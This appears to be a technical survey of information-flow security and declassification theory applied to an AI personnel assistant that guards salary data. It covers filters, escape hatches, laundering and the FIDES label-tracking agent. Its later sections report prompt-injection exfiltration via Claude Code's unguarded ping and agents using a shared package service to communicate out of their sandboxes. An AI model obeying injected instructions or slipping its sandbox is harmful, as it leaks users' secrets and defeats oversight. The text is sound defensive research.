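Now suppose the path from the downgrader to Public has the label "team average", and $I$ returns the mean of the four salaries. Ana, Ben, Cem and Dana earn 40, 50, 60 and 90 in history $\alpha$, and 40, 60, 70 and 70 in history $\beta$. The mean is 60 in both, so after the downgrader publishes, $fta_{Public}$ is a list with the single item 60 in both histories, and employees must see the same thing. TA-security allows them to see different things, because the downgrader knows different salaries in the two histories.

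The replies "60" and "The average is sixty thousand" both comply. "Dana earns 90" does not, because a truthful assistant could not write it after $\beta$. "One person earns far more than the others" contains no figure or name, but it fails for the same reason. Even harmless-looking wording can fail the test. If the assistant writes "The average is 60" after $\alpha$ and "The team averages 60" after $\beta$, the choice of phrase reveals information about individual salaries.

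A filter may use only what its sender is entitled to know. Formally, if two histories $\alpha$ and $\beta$ satisfy $fta_u(\alpha) = fta_u(\beta)$, then $I(f)(\alpha, a) = I(f)(\beta, a)$ for every action $a$ by $u$. Suppose the company wanted to publish the average salary of the people at work today, but its policy gave the salary downgrader no access to the calendar. Two histories could then look identical to the downgrader but require different outputs. This filter violates the condition because no component with only the downgrader's access could compute it.

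Because a filter takes the whole history as input, it can also control when a release happens. Chong and van der Meyden model the Starlight Interactive Link, a device that lets one keyboard and mouse control both a secret network and a less secret one. In their model, the filter always reveals to the less secret network that the user has switched networks, but it reveals keystrokes only after an odd number of switches, when that network is active. The company could write a filter that returns nothing until HR closes the pay round and the average from then on.

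Their downgrader example is closer to a document store. Two groups of secret users, $P$ and $C$, share a store, and a downgrader releases some of its contents to the public. $P$'s activity may become public, but $C$'s may not. In a government agency, $C$ could be the covert employees. The filter, called *rel*, returns the downgrader's action and everything the downgrader would know if $C$ were cut off from the rest of the system.

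Chong and van der Meyden prove two results about every system that complies with this specification. A domain "knows" a fact if the fact holds in every history that looks the same to that domain. In this sense, the public domain never knows anything that depends on $C$'s actions, and it knows nothing about what $C$, $P$ or the store have done since the downgrader last acted.

The filter *rel* selects information by its origin. An assistant could comply with it by answering from a copy of the store that never contained $C$'s records. This would not work for the team average, which depends on all four salaries, so the company's filter has to select by content.

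A policy can also require a general property of the filter instead of specifying one function. In an election example, Chong and van der Meyden allow any filter whose output stays the same when voters swap ballots. This rule allows a vote count but not a ballot with the voter's name on it. The same rule would be too weak for the company's salary statistics. The sorted list 40, 50, 60, 90 also stays the same when employees swap salaries, and anyone who knows that Dana is the best paid could read off Dana's salary.

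### Who applies the filter and who writes it

Chong and van der Meyden say that an operating system or network can sometimes enforce the filter on a path, but that in general the policy relies on the sending component, the downgrader, to apply it. With their theory, one can prove that a system satisfies the policy on a machine that enforces read and write permissions by checking those permissions and then verifying each trusted component separately.

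In the personnel example, the permissions would close every other route from the records to employees. Someone would then have to show that the downgrader's output depends on the salaries only through their mean. That is easy for a ten-line program that adds four numbers and divides by four, but a language model has no short program to inspect. The filter still defines a leak exactly, but it provides no method for showing that the model never leaks.

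Someone also has to write the filter or the escape hatch (an expression over secrets whose value a policy allows to become public), and the theory does not help with this. The team average takes one line, but suppose the company wants to release a summary of Dana's performance review "without the medical details". Whoever writes that filter would have to specify exactly what a reader may learn from the summary of every review that Dana's manager might write. If a review says that Dana missed a deadline in March because of an operation, they must decide whether the missed deadline counts as a medical detail.

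### Models that sample their output

Chong and van der Meyden assume a deterministic machine, in which the history determines what everyone observes. A language model that samples its words does not fit this assumption.

Engelhardt and colleagues extended TA-security to nondeterministic machines by comparing sets of possibilities. A domain's view is the record of all its own actions and observations, without repeats of an unchanged observation. Writing $poss(view_u \mid \alpha)$ for the set of views that $u$ might have after $\alpha$, they require

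$$ta_u(\alpha) = ta_u(\beta) \;\Rightarrow\; poss(view_u \mid \alpha) = poss(view_u \mid \beta).$$

They compare whole views because the latest observation can look harmless by itself. Suppose the assistant picks at random between two phrasings of a reply. When an employee repeats the question, the assistant uses the same phrasing if Dana has a medical appointment and switches otherwise. The employee can then learn whether Dana has an appointment by comparing the two replies, although neither reveals it alone.

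In systems with randomness, colluding users can also learn secrets that none of them could learn alone. In one example from Engelhardt and colleagues, two public users each see a random bit. The bits are equal unless a secret action has happened, in which case they are opposite, so the users can detect the action by comparing bits. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore also define versions of security for groups, depending on whether the members share information during the run or only afterwards. In deterministic systems, all these versions are equivalent to TA-security.

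Comparing sets of possible answers does not work well for language models, because it ignores how likely each answer is. A model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible next word. If the software samples from the full distribution, every text up to the length limit is possible whatever the store contains, so the sets are always equal. An assistant would pass even if it wrote "Dana earns 90" in 99% of its answers when this was true and in one in a million when it was false.

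Backes and Pfitzmann (2003), in *Intransitive Non-Interference for Cryptographic Purposes*, use probabilities instead. Their basic test for a forbidden flow is a guessing game. The secret side receives a random bit $b$ and tries to communicate it, and the public side outputs a guess $b^*$. The system is secure if

$$P(b = b^*) \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + s(k),$$

where $s(k)$ is a small error that depends on a security parameter $k$, which in cryptography is often the length of a key. In the perfect version the error is zero. In the computational version everyone has limited computing time, and the error must shrink faster than one divided by any polynomial in $k$.

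A downgrader legitimately helps the public side with its guess. Backes and Pfitzmann therefore add a referee who sees only the messages that a trusted party has marked for release. If the public side can beat chance by more than the small error, the referee must be able to as well.

In the company, suppose $b$ decides whether Cem earns 60 and Dana 90, or the other way round. The average is 60 either way, so a referee who sees only the average can do no better than chance at guessing $b$. If an employee who reads the assistant's answers guesses $b$ correctly 60% of the time, the system fails. If $b$ instead decides whether Dana earns 90 or 94, the average is 60 or 61, so the referee and the employee can both guess correctly and the system passes.

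The basic definition does not compare how well the referee and the public side guess $b$. If the released message gave the referee a faint hint about $b$, an assistant that revealed $b$ completely would still pass. Backes and Pfitzmann allow for a stronger version that requires the referee to guess at least as well as the public side.

They also show how a secret bit $b$ can pass through two intermediaries without either noticing. The sender picks a random bit $r$, sends $r$ through one intermediary, and sends the exclusive-or of $b$ and $r$ through the other. Each intermediary sees what looks like a random bit, but the recipient can combine the two messages to recover $b$. A company with several downgraders would therefore have to judge their outputs together. Backes and Pfitzmann do this in another definition, which requires that any group of intermediaries that blocks every path can, as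 a group, recognise the message.

The theory can therefore handle sampling if it compares probability distributions. For the personnel assistant, any two sets of records with the same average must produce the same, or nearly the same, distribution over answers. The assistant is guaranteed to meet this condition if a simple program computes the average and the language model receives only the question and the number 60. The model may still choose its words randomly, but they cannot depend on individual salaries.

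If the model reads the salaries itself, someone has to bound the difference between two distributions over long texts. The cryptographic meaning of "small" does not help much here, because a language model has no setting that provably makes leaks rarer in the way that lengthening a key can make the chance of a break negligible.

### Translating policies for existing tools

Most software that checks programs for leaks assumes a transitive policy. *Nontransitive Policies Transpiled*, by Ahmadpanah, Askarov and Sabelfeld, shows how to use such software for the "nontransitive" policies introduced by Lu and Zhang. If A may send to B and B to C, but A may not send to C, a nontransitive policy forbids A's information from reaching C even through B. These policies are therefore different from intransitive ones. A social network might use such a rule to let friends, but not friends of friends, see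 a photo. Under such a policy, the company's downgrader could publish the canteen menu but not the average salary.

The translation labels data with sets of components. Data that starts in the store has the label {Store}, and the downgrader's own data has the label {Downgrader}. The checker allows data onto a public page only if its label is contained in {Downgrader, Public}. It accepts the menu but rejects a salary that travels through the downgrader, because the salary keeps the label {Store}. The labels keep the two kinds of data apart, much as Rushby's two isolated halves do, but without splitting the component.

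To make this work, the translation also rewrites the program to give each variable separate copies for its starting, working and final values. Ahmadpanah and colleagues prove that the original program satisfies the nontransitive policy exactly when the rewritten program satisfies the transitive one.

The main drawback is that a policy with $n$ components needs $2^n$ labels, which is more than a million for 20 components. A purpose-built checker does not have to store them all, but JOANA, the existing Java analyser that the team used, does, so its memory use grows exponentially. In an alternative encoding, the number of labels grows only with $n^2$, and building the encoding takes time proportional to $n^4$ in the worst case. However, its labels record less about where data came from, and it lacks the full encoding's support for declassification and changing policies.

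The company could use this method for data that must never reach employees, such as the medical reasons for Dana's absences. To release the average, it would still have to write an exception into the policy.

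## Policies that define the released information

To write that exception, the company has to decide which aspect of the release to restrict. Most of the definitions that Sabelfeld and Sands reviewed restrict only one of their four aspects: *what*, *who*, *where* and *when*. For example, a shop's policy might let it log at most four digits of a customer's credit card number per purchase. This limits what the shop releases but not who picks the digits, so an attacker who can pick different digits each time can collect the whole number.

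### The four dimensions

Policies about *what* is released can specify the permitted content exactly, or only its quantity, such as a number of bits. Policies about *who* releases it often label each piece of data with its owner and let only the owner release it. A later requirement, robust declassification, adds that an attacker must not be able to influence the release.

*Where* can refer to the levels of a policy, as with Rushby's downgrader, or to the program's text, in which the programmer marks the statements that may release something. Under *when*, Sabelfeld and Sands include both rules about events and definitions from cryptography. Under the cryptographic definitions, an attacker with realistic computing time cannot learn the whole secret, or has only a tiny chance of learning anything.

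"Declassification: Dimensions and Principles" classifies policies by what information is released, who releases it, and where and when the release happens. The paper also considers adding "how" and "why", but concludes that "how" reduces to a combination of the other dimensions and that "why" belongs to the design of a system, before anyone writes code. For example, a company's reason for publishing its average salary would not appear in any of these policies.

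### Which secrets must look alike

A policy about *what* is released can be an equivalence relation, which sorts the possible values of a secret into groups. The observer may learn only which group the secret is in and must not be able to distinguish two values in the same group.

Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate this with parity. Suppose a program may reveal whether a secret whole number is even or odd. The relation is

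$$m \;\textit{Parity}\; n \;\Leftrightarrow\; m \bmod 2 = n \bmod 2.$$

It has two groups, which Jia, in *Information Flow Type Systems*, a set of lecture notes, calls "bags". Let $s(m)$ be the program's public output when the secret is $m$ and the public inputs stay fixed. The program reveals at most the parity if, for all $m$ and $n$,

$$m \;\textit{Parity}\; n \;\Rightarrow\; s(m) = s(n).$$

A program meets the condition if an attacker who already knows the parity learns nothing more from it. If the relation puts every value in one group, the condition becomes ordinary noninterference. If each value has its own group, the condition always holds and the program may reveal everything. Sabelfeld and Sands trace the idea to work by Cohen in the 1970s.

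For the personnel assistant, let two salary lists be equivalent when they have the same average. The filter function for the team average produces this relation. The lists (40, 50, 60, 90) and (55, 55, 65, 65) both have the average 60, so the assistant must give employees the same public output for both. The answer "the four salaries total 240" meets this requirement, since anyone can compute the total from the average.

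"Nobody earns more than 100" is true for both lists, but it is not safe to release, because it is false for (20, 20, 20, 180), which has the same average. A factual statement is safe only if it follows from the average together with what employees already know.

Instead of writing a function, a developer can describe a relation that states which versions of the data must look alike. For example, the company could require that two versions of Dana's performance review look alike if they differ only in the medical reason for an absence. To test this, someone can give the assistant each version in turn, ask the same question many times, and compare the answers. A consistent difference would show a leak, but agreement on one pair would be little evidence about other pairs.

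Equivalence relations are transitive, so if $a$ must look like $b$, and $b$ must look like $c$, then $a$ must look like $c$. Suppose the company wants to reveal Dana's salary only roughly, and requires any two salaries within 5 of each other to look alike. Then 40 must look like 45, 45 like 50, and so on up to 90, so the assistant may not reveal anything about her salary. The company would have to use fixed bands instead, such as 80 to 89 and 90 to 99.

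### Escape hatches and laundering

Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, let programmers write the policy into the program itself. A programmer marks an expression with `declassify`, and its value may then become public. These marked expressions are the escape hatches. The mark does not change what the program computes. For the personnel example, the program is

```
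avg := declassify((ana + ben + cem + dana) / 4, low)
```

Here `low` means public. Let a memory $M$ give a value to every variable, and write $M_1 =_L M_2$ when two memories agree on all public variables. Let $c(M)$ be the memory after program $c$ has run from $M$, and let $e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the escape hatches in $c$. With only two levels, secret and public, the program satisfies *delimited release* if, for all memories $M_1$ and $M_2$,

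$$M_1 =_L M_2 \;\text{ and }\; e_i(M_1) = e_i(M_2) \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; c(M_1) =_L c(M_2).$$

If two starting memories look the same to the public and every hatch has the same value in both, running the program from each must give the same public results. The condition applies only when both runs finish, so it does not cover leaks through a program that hangs.

The purpose of the definition is to rule out "laundering", in which a program uses a legitimate release to smuggle out something else. The following program copies Dana's salary over the others and then releases "the average":

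```
ana := dana; ben := dana; cem := dana;
avg := declassify((ana + ben + cem + dana) / 4, low)
```

The last line is the same as in the honest program, but it now publishes Dana's salary. The two salary lists expose the attack:

| Salaries at the start | Hatch at the start | Published "average" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40, 50, 60, 90 | 60 | 90 |
| 55, 55, 65, 65 | 60 | 65 |

The hatch has the value 60 in both initial memories, so the definition requires the same public result in both runs. The results are 90 and 65, so the program fails. The check works because the definition evaluates the hatch on the initial memory. If it used the values at the moment of release, the hatch would be 90 in one run and 65 in the other, and the policy would permit the difference.

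A retrieval agent could launder data without overwriting any records. Suppose it has a tool that averages the salaries of any employees it names. If it names only Dana, the tool returns Dana's salary, 90. The hatch for the team average does not permit this release either.

Another of Sabelfeld and Myers's examples is an electronic wallet that reveals whether it holds enough money for a purchase. If it does, the program subtracts the price from the secret balance and adds it to a public total. An attacker can read the balance by running this program in a loop with prices of 4, 2 and 1. If the wallet holds 5, it can pay the 4, cannot pay the 2 with the remaining 1, and can pay the 1, so the public total reaches 5. Delimited release permits the single purchase but not the loop, because the escape hatch covers only the comparison between the initial balance and the initial price.

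Sabelfeld and Myers also give a type system, a set of rules that a compiler can check without running the program. Its main additional rule is that a program may not change a variable before using it in a hatch. They prove that every program that passes the check satisfies delimited release, but the check is stricter than the definition. It rejects a program that replaces a secret number with its parity and then declassifies the result, even though this reveals less than declassifying the original number.

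### What delimited release cannot express

Delimited release accepts some programs that a security engineer would reject. Suppose a program declassifies $f(h)$, where $h$ is a secret and $f$ is one-to-one, and then publishes $h$ itself. Delimited release accepts this program because any two memories with the same value of $f(h)$ also have the same $h$. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that this matters for encryption and hashing. A developer may declare the hash of a password as an escape hatch, assuming that nobody can recover the password from it. The definition then allows the program to publish the password itself if no other password has the same hash.

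The definition assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could try every password. This is unrealistic for a long random password but realistic for a salary, because anyone who knows the hash function can hash every plausible salary and look for a match. So in the personnel system, the company should treat a plain hash of Dana's salary as if it were the salary.

Another problem is that a hatch can permit a leak elsewhere in the program, even if the hatch never runs:

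```
if true then page := dana
else page := declassify(dana, low)
```

The program always takes the unmarked branch and publishes Dana's salary. Delimited release accepts the program because `dana` appears in a hatch somewhere in its text.

Some simple policies are also impossible to write. Suppose the assistant may reveal either Ana's salary or Dana's, but not both. A program that can do either needs both escape hatches, and Sabelfeld and Myers acknowledge that their definition then permits the release of both salaries. No single equivalence relation can express this policy. To permit the release of Ana's salary, the relation must separate any two lists in which her salary differs. It must do the same for Dana's, and a program may then reveal both.

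*A Logical Account of Secure Declassification* (Banerjee and Naumann, 2006) proposes a different rule for such cases. Two runs must give the same result if they start with the same value for at least one of the two secrets. This rule is too strict. If Ana earns 40 in one run and 45 in the other, while Dana earns 90 in both, the results must match, so the program cannot reveal Ana's salary. By the same argument, it cannot reveal Dana's. A better rule would have two separate conditions, one allowing the result to depend only on Ana's salary and the other only on Dana's, and would require the program to meet at least one of them for each public input.

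Banerjee and Naumann's method works better when a policy changes during a program, because it attaches separate conditions to separate pieces of code. In a sealed auction with two bidders, for example, the code that collects bids must keep each bid from influencing the other. The code that announces the result may then reveal the winner and the winning bid, but not the losing bid.

A policy's meaning also depends on which version of the secret it refers to. Lux and Mantel (2009) found that policies with similar notation can differ significantly in meaning. Delimited release refers to the values at the start of a run, which is clear for a program that reads its input once. But an assistant may run for months while HR edits the records. The company would have to specify whether "the average" means the figure when the employee asked, when the assistant fetched the records, or at the end of the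 last pay round.

### Policies as permitted computations

In *Downgrading Policies and Relaxed Noninterference*, Li and Zdancewic (2005) attach a set of functions to each secret. If a program applies one of these functions to the secret, the result is public. The identity function releases the whole secret, and a constant function releases nothing because its output doesn't depend on the secret.

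Their type checker follows the permitted computation step by step. In one example, a program may release only the result of comparing the lowest 64 bits of a secret's hash with a public number. After computing the hash, the program must still take the lowest 64 bits and compare them before the result becomes public. If the program instead divides the hash by 3 and keeps the remainder, the remainder stays secret because no permitted step can make it public.

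A policy can also release a value computed from several secrets. In Li and Zdancewic's example, the sum of two secret numbers is public, and the team average would be released the same way.

The security guarantee, *relaxed noninterference*, says that every accepted program with a public result is equivalent to one of the form

$$f\,(n_1\,\sigma_1)\,\dots\,(n_k\,\sigma_k),$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is a secret, each $n_i$ is a function that the policy permits for it, and $f$ contains no secrets. All of the program's information about the secrets therefore comes through the permitted functions.

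This still allows a program to use a permitted function many times. For example, if a password policy permits only an equality test, which reveals whether a guess is correct, a program can try 0, 1, 2 and so on until the test succeeds, and then print the password. Li and Zdancewic accept this because the attack takes time exponential in the length of the password. A random 64-bit password has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible values. But if Dana's salary is a whole number of thousands between 20 and 200, a program could test all 181 possibilities almost instantly.

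When treated as an equivalence relation on secrets, the equality test permits as much as the identity function, because any two different secrets give different answers to some guess. Li and Zdancewic distinguish the two by using a limited set of rules to decide when programs are equivalent. Under the usual notion of equivalence, a loop that tries guesses until one matches the password would be equivalent to the password itself, since it always returns the password. A program could then print the password directly and still satisfy the equality-test policy.

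Sabelfeld and Sands object that it is unclear what general guarantee Li and Zdancewic's rules provide. One suggestion is to count programs as equivalent only if they also take similar amounts of time, so that nobody could extract a secret faster than by using the permitted functions. However, the rules do not preserve running time in Li and Zdancewic's execution model.

Under delimited release, an escape hatch for "Dana's salary equals the guess" covers only the guess in the initial memory, so a loop within a single run may not try others. But an employee can start a new run by sending another question with a new guess, and the definition does not limit the number of runs.

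Li and Zdancewic also note that their framework checks whether a program follows its policy but does not check the policy itself. They expect the policy to be far shorter than the program and so easier for a person to review. In the salary example, a reviewer would have to notice that the equality test gives employees a practical way to find Dana's salary.

### Marked points in the code

A policy can also restrict which statements release data. In *Controlled Declassification based on Intransitive Noninterference*, Mantel and Sands apply intransitive policies to program code. Their policies combine an ordinary ordering of security levels with a separate list of permitted exceptions. A program may use an exception only at a marked assignment, written here in square brackets. For example, `[page := avg]` may copy the average from a secret variable to a public page.

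The security condition compares two runs of a program step by step, starting from memories that look the same to an observer. After an ordinary step, the memories must still look the same. After a step marked as a release, they may differ, but only if the policy permits that exception and only because of differences at the level from which the program releases data. The comparison then restarts from every pair of memories that look the same, so an unmarked leak violates the condition even if it comes right after a permitted release.

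The condition also rules out some leaks that come from which statement runs. Suppose a program runs `[page := a]` if Dana is ill and `[page := b]` otherwise. The program fails the condition even though both assignments are marked, because the page may also reveal which one ran, and therefore whether Dana is ill. The programmer must first release the result of the test at a separate marked point, then branch on the public copy.

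But like Rushby's definition, the condition doesn't limit what a release can contain. It accepts `[page := dana]` if the policy allows any release from that level to the public page. It also accepts the laundering attack on the average, because copying one secret salary over another is an ordinary assignment between secret variables.

*Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security* (Mantel and Reinhard, 2007) adds escape hatches to restrict content as well. In its example, each email must pass through a filter before it reaches the reader, and the filter also publishes whether the email contained malware. The rules about *where* prevent an email from bypassing the filter, and the escape hatches limit what the filter can publish to the result of the malware check.

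More recent work extends rules about *where* to programs that pass functions as data. *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (Menz, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) explains why older definitions have trouble with such programs. The older definitions classify a function that copies a secret to a public variable when called as secure, because it does nothing until then. A program that applies this function to itself leaks the secret, even though both of its parts counted as secure.

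Menz and colleagues define security so that secure parts always combine into a secure whole. They control release with "locks". In their example, the public may see a conference's accepted papers only in parts of the program that open a lock named "published". The company could similarly protect the average with a lock that its software opens only after checking that the pay round has closed.

### Four principles for checking a definition

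Because these definitions accept and reject different programs, Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles as sanity checks:

- **Semantic consistency.** If someone replaces a part of a program that contains no declassification with another part that behaves identically, the verdict on the program should stay the same.
- **Conservativity.** A program without declassification should count as secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference.
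- **Monotonicity of release.** Adding a declassification to a secure program should not make it insecure.
- **Non-occlusion.** A declassification should not hide other leaks.

A deliberately naive definition shows why the last principle is needed. It accepts a program if, for every pair of runs, either the two look alike to the public or at least one of them executes a declassification. It satisfies the other three principles, yet it would accept a program that publishes the average salary and then prints all four salaries.

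Sabelfeld and Sands assess the three main definitions as follows:

| Principle | Delimited release | Relaxed noninterference | Mantel and Sands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic consistency | yes | no | yes, with a caveat |
| Conservativity | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity of release | yes | yes | no |
| Non-occlusion | no | yes | yes |

Delimited release does not satisfy non-occlusion because an escape hatch in code that never runs can hide a real leak. In *Localized Delimited Release*, Askarov and Sabelfeld restrict both what information is released and where in the program it is released, to make laundering harder.

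Relaxed noninterference fails semantic consistency because its limited rules do not recognise every pair of programs that behave the same. However, the same limits usefully prevent the guessing loop from counting as the password. Mantel and Sands's condition comes with the caveat that it treats two programs as equivalent only if they also run at the same speed.

Mantel and Sands's condition fails monotonicity because it assumes that an observer can see when a marked statement runs, even if the statement changes nothing. Consider this program:

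```
if dana = 90 then [page := page] else page := page
```

Neither branch changes the page, but the program fails the condition because an observer who could see the mark would learn whether Dana earns 90. Without the brackets, the program is secure. Mantel and Reinhard fix this by dropping the requirement that a marked step in one run match a marked step in the other.

Sabelfeld and Sands allow definitions that fail some of the four principles, but they regard each failure as a warning that needs an explanation. Banerjee and Naumann criticise the principles for being only partly precise. Mantel and Reinhard add that nobody can formally prove non-occlusion for a new definition of security, because the proof would need an independent definition of what counts as a leak.

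Mantel and Reinhard also found that monotonicity conflicts with the ability to check programs in parts. Suppose one program sets the salaries of Ana, Ben and Cem to zero in its working memory and publishes nothing, so it is harmless by itself. A second program publishes the average of the four salaries, as the policy allows. If the second program runs after the first on the same memory, it publishes 22.5, and anyone can multiply this by four to get Dana's salary of 90.

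A definition that accepts both programs separately cannot guarantee that they are secure together. To keep that guarantee, one of Mantel and Reinhard's definitions rejects the program that sets salaries to zero whenever the policy has a hatch for the average. The same program is secure without the hatch, so permitting an additional release makes it insecure, which violates monotonicity. Their other definition accepts the program and satisfies monotonicity, but developers have to check combinations of programs as a whole.

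This conflict matters for agents, which may call tools in an order that nobody planned. To make separate checks safe, Mantel and Reinhard's type system forbids programs from changing any variable that a hatch uses in a calculation. The company could follow the same rule by giving the assistant's tools read-only access to the salary records. The averaging tool should also fetch all four salaries itself, rather than let the model supply the figures or choose the names.

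## Tracking secrets through a retrieval agent

A fixed averaging tool with read-only access protects only one release. The assistant also sends emails, runs searches and writes log entries, and any of these can reveal a salary. To enforce a policy on releases, the company needs to know every route that salary data can take through the assistant.

### The agent as a graph of domains

The personnel assistant needs five domains. Store holds the records, Retriever searches them, and Model is the language model together with its context. Downgrader decides what leaves the system. Employees type questions and read the replies. An intransitive policy would allow these flows:

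$$\text{Store} \leadsto \text{Retriever} \leadsto \text{Model} \leadsto \text{Downgrader} \leadsto \text{Employees}$$

$$\text{Employees} \leadsto \text{Model}, \qquad \text{Model} \leadsto \text{Retriever}$$

Every other sink, such as outgoing email or the log, would be another domain that only Downgrader may write to. The policy forbids everything else, including Store $\leadsto$ Employees and Model $\leadsto$ Employees.

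The second line is needed because the question has to reach the model, and the model chooses its own searches. These permissions create loops, such as the one from Employees through Model and Downgrader back to Employees. Under a multilevel policy, clearance can only stay the same or rise along a permitted flow, so all domains on a loop would have the same clearance, and Employees could read the model's context.

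A retriever that also searches the public web is itself a sink. A search for "recovery time after knee surgery Dana" would reveal information about Dana's health to the search company, so web searches would have to pass through the downgrader too.

Suppose the company leaves out Downgrader and allows Model $\leadsto$ Employees, which makes the model its own downgrader. Such a policy lets any downgrader pass on everything it has read, so the model is allowed to reveal Dana's salary. A filter function would help only if someone could prove that the model applies it. The theory therefore requires every output to pass through a separate component that is simple enough to verify.

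*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends the same design. In it, developers treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats a program, and place a "reference monitor" outside the model to check every request against a policy.

Real systems often leave a route unguarded. The coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly allowed `ping` without it. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file that told the agent to read secret keys and `ping` an address containing them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. In a later incident, OpenAI ran agents in separate sandboxes that shared a service for downloading software packages, which the agents used to communicate with each other and reach the internet.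 A policy graph that omits such a service does not protect against leaks through it.

### Filtering by permission before retrieval

The simplest control applies at the start of the path, where the retriever checks who is asking and fetches only documents that person may read. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists two systems of this kind. AC-RAG applies fine-grained permissions to retrieved knowledge, and Retrieval Pivot checks permissions at every step as the software follows links between items in a graph.

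If the filter works, the other documents never enter the model's context, so the answer cannot depend on them, even if an attacker has taken over the model. The system then satisfies noninterference for those documents. This guarantee can fail if the software filters passages after ranking them. Suppose it picks the five passages closest to a question and then removes the forbidden ones. A question about Dana's surgery might leave one passage instead of five, and the thin answer would suggest that the store holds restricted documents on the subject. The software can avoid this by filtering before it ranks the passages.

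Filtering does not help with the average salary because it is still a form of access control. When Ben asks for the average, the assistant either cannot read the other three records or can read them and say anything about them. Xu and colleagues define a middle category that a permission filter lacks, "protected knowledge", which is content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a policy permits.

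The filter also checks only the permissions of the person who asks, although the output may go to someone else. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article on adding flow control to agents, gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to reply to his unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is not authorised to see those figures yet. Alex is allowed to read both emails, so a permission filter admits both, and the agent may include the sales figures in its reply to Marco.

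### Labels that travel with the data

Current systems handle Alex's case by attaching labels to data and checking them on the way out:

1. When a tool returns a document, the software attaches a label that lists who may read it. Priya's email gets {Alex, Priya} and Marco's gets {Alex, Marco}.
2. When documents mix in the model's context, the software joins their labels. Only people who could read both emails may read anything derived from both, so the joined label is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.
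3. Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the recipients with the label. Marco is not in {Alex}, so the engine blocks the reply or asks Alex to approve it.

If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the joined label would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send the reply without asking.

The policy engine takes the place of Downgrader in the graph. It checks only labels, not content, so nothing the model writes can make it grant an exception. But this also blocks some releases the company may want. Suppose only HR and the employee concerned may read each salary record in the personnel store. An average of the records labeled {HR, Ana}, {HR, Ben}, {HR, Cem} and {HR, Dana} gets the intersection of those labels, {HR}, so the engine stops the assistant from telling Ana even the average. Labels enforce the path in the graph, but to release the average, the company still has to add a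 component that can change a label.

### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that tracks labels through an agent. Besides its list of readers, each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether an attacker could have influenced it. FIDES checks tool calls against two main policies:

- A call with serious consequences must depend only on trusted data.
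- Data may go to a channel only if everyone on that channel may read it.

A deployment can enforce both policies or choose one for each tool. (Enforcing the first without the second is a form of robust declassification.)

In a basic agent that tracks labels, a single secret document restricts every later action, because the whole context takes on the document's label. To avoid this, when a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

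Suppose an HR manager asks the assistant to mail the salary records to the head of HR and then post the canteen menu on a public page. The model calls a tool to read the records and receives the name `#read_records_0` instead of their contents. It then writes a call that mails `#read_records_0` to the head of HR. Just before the call runs, FIDES replaces the name with the records and checks their label against the recipient. The salaries never entered the model's context, so the context still counts as public and the assistant can post the menu.

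Some tasks require a model to read the data. FIDES can pass the variable to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. The output goes into another variable with the labels of everything the quarantined model read. FIDES can limit this output to a type such as yes or no, which a policy may treat more leniently. The main model can also inspect the variable directly, but then the context takes on the variable's label.

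#### What the guarantee covers

FIDES enforces a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Take one run of the agent that starts from data $d_1$, and let $g$ be the combined effect of its tool calls on the data. Write $d_1 =_L d_2$ when two sets of data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires, for every $d_2$,

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

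If someone repeats the same tool calls on different secrets, the public results must be the same. This definition doesn't cover cases where different secrets would have led the agent to make different calls.

For example, suppose the assistant reads why Dana is away and opens her office for public booking only if she is on holiday. Opening the booking page has the same effect whatever the records contain, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. But an employee who knows the rule and sees the page open learns that Dana is on holiday. This is the kind of implicit flow Denning described. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because noninterference would, in effect, bar an agent that had read a secret from using any tool with publicly visible effects. Their analysis also assumes a deterministic model and leaves out side channels such as timing.

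By default, FIDES does not check the agent's answers to its own user. That is reasonable if the user may read everything the agent reads and the danger comes from third parties. But in the personnel assistant, the company is keeping salaries secret from the user, so the assistant's developers would have to check final answers as well, which FIDES allows.

#### Measured security and utility

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings, such as an office workspace and a bank. Attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a basic agent without policy checks carried out 152 injected attacks, excluding cases the benchmark had misjudged. Without these checks, FIDES carried out 21, because the model could still choose to inspect untrusted variables. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

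The checks also blocked legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks. With o1, a stronger model at the time, the advantage was 16 points. Many of the remaining failures were unavoidable under the policy. For instance, some banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

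In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent can do without asking a person for approval. Using o3-mini, FIDES completed 50.1% of AgentDojo tasks with no approvals, compared with 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. Prudentia lets a user vouch for untrusted data but not declassify secret data. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because the right decision often depends on the situation, and they preferred to ask a person about each call.

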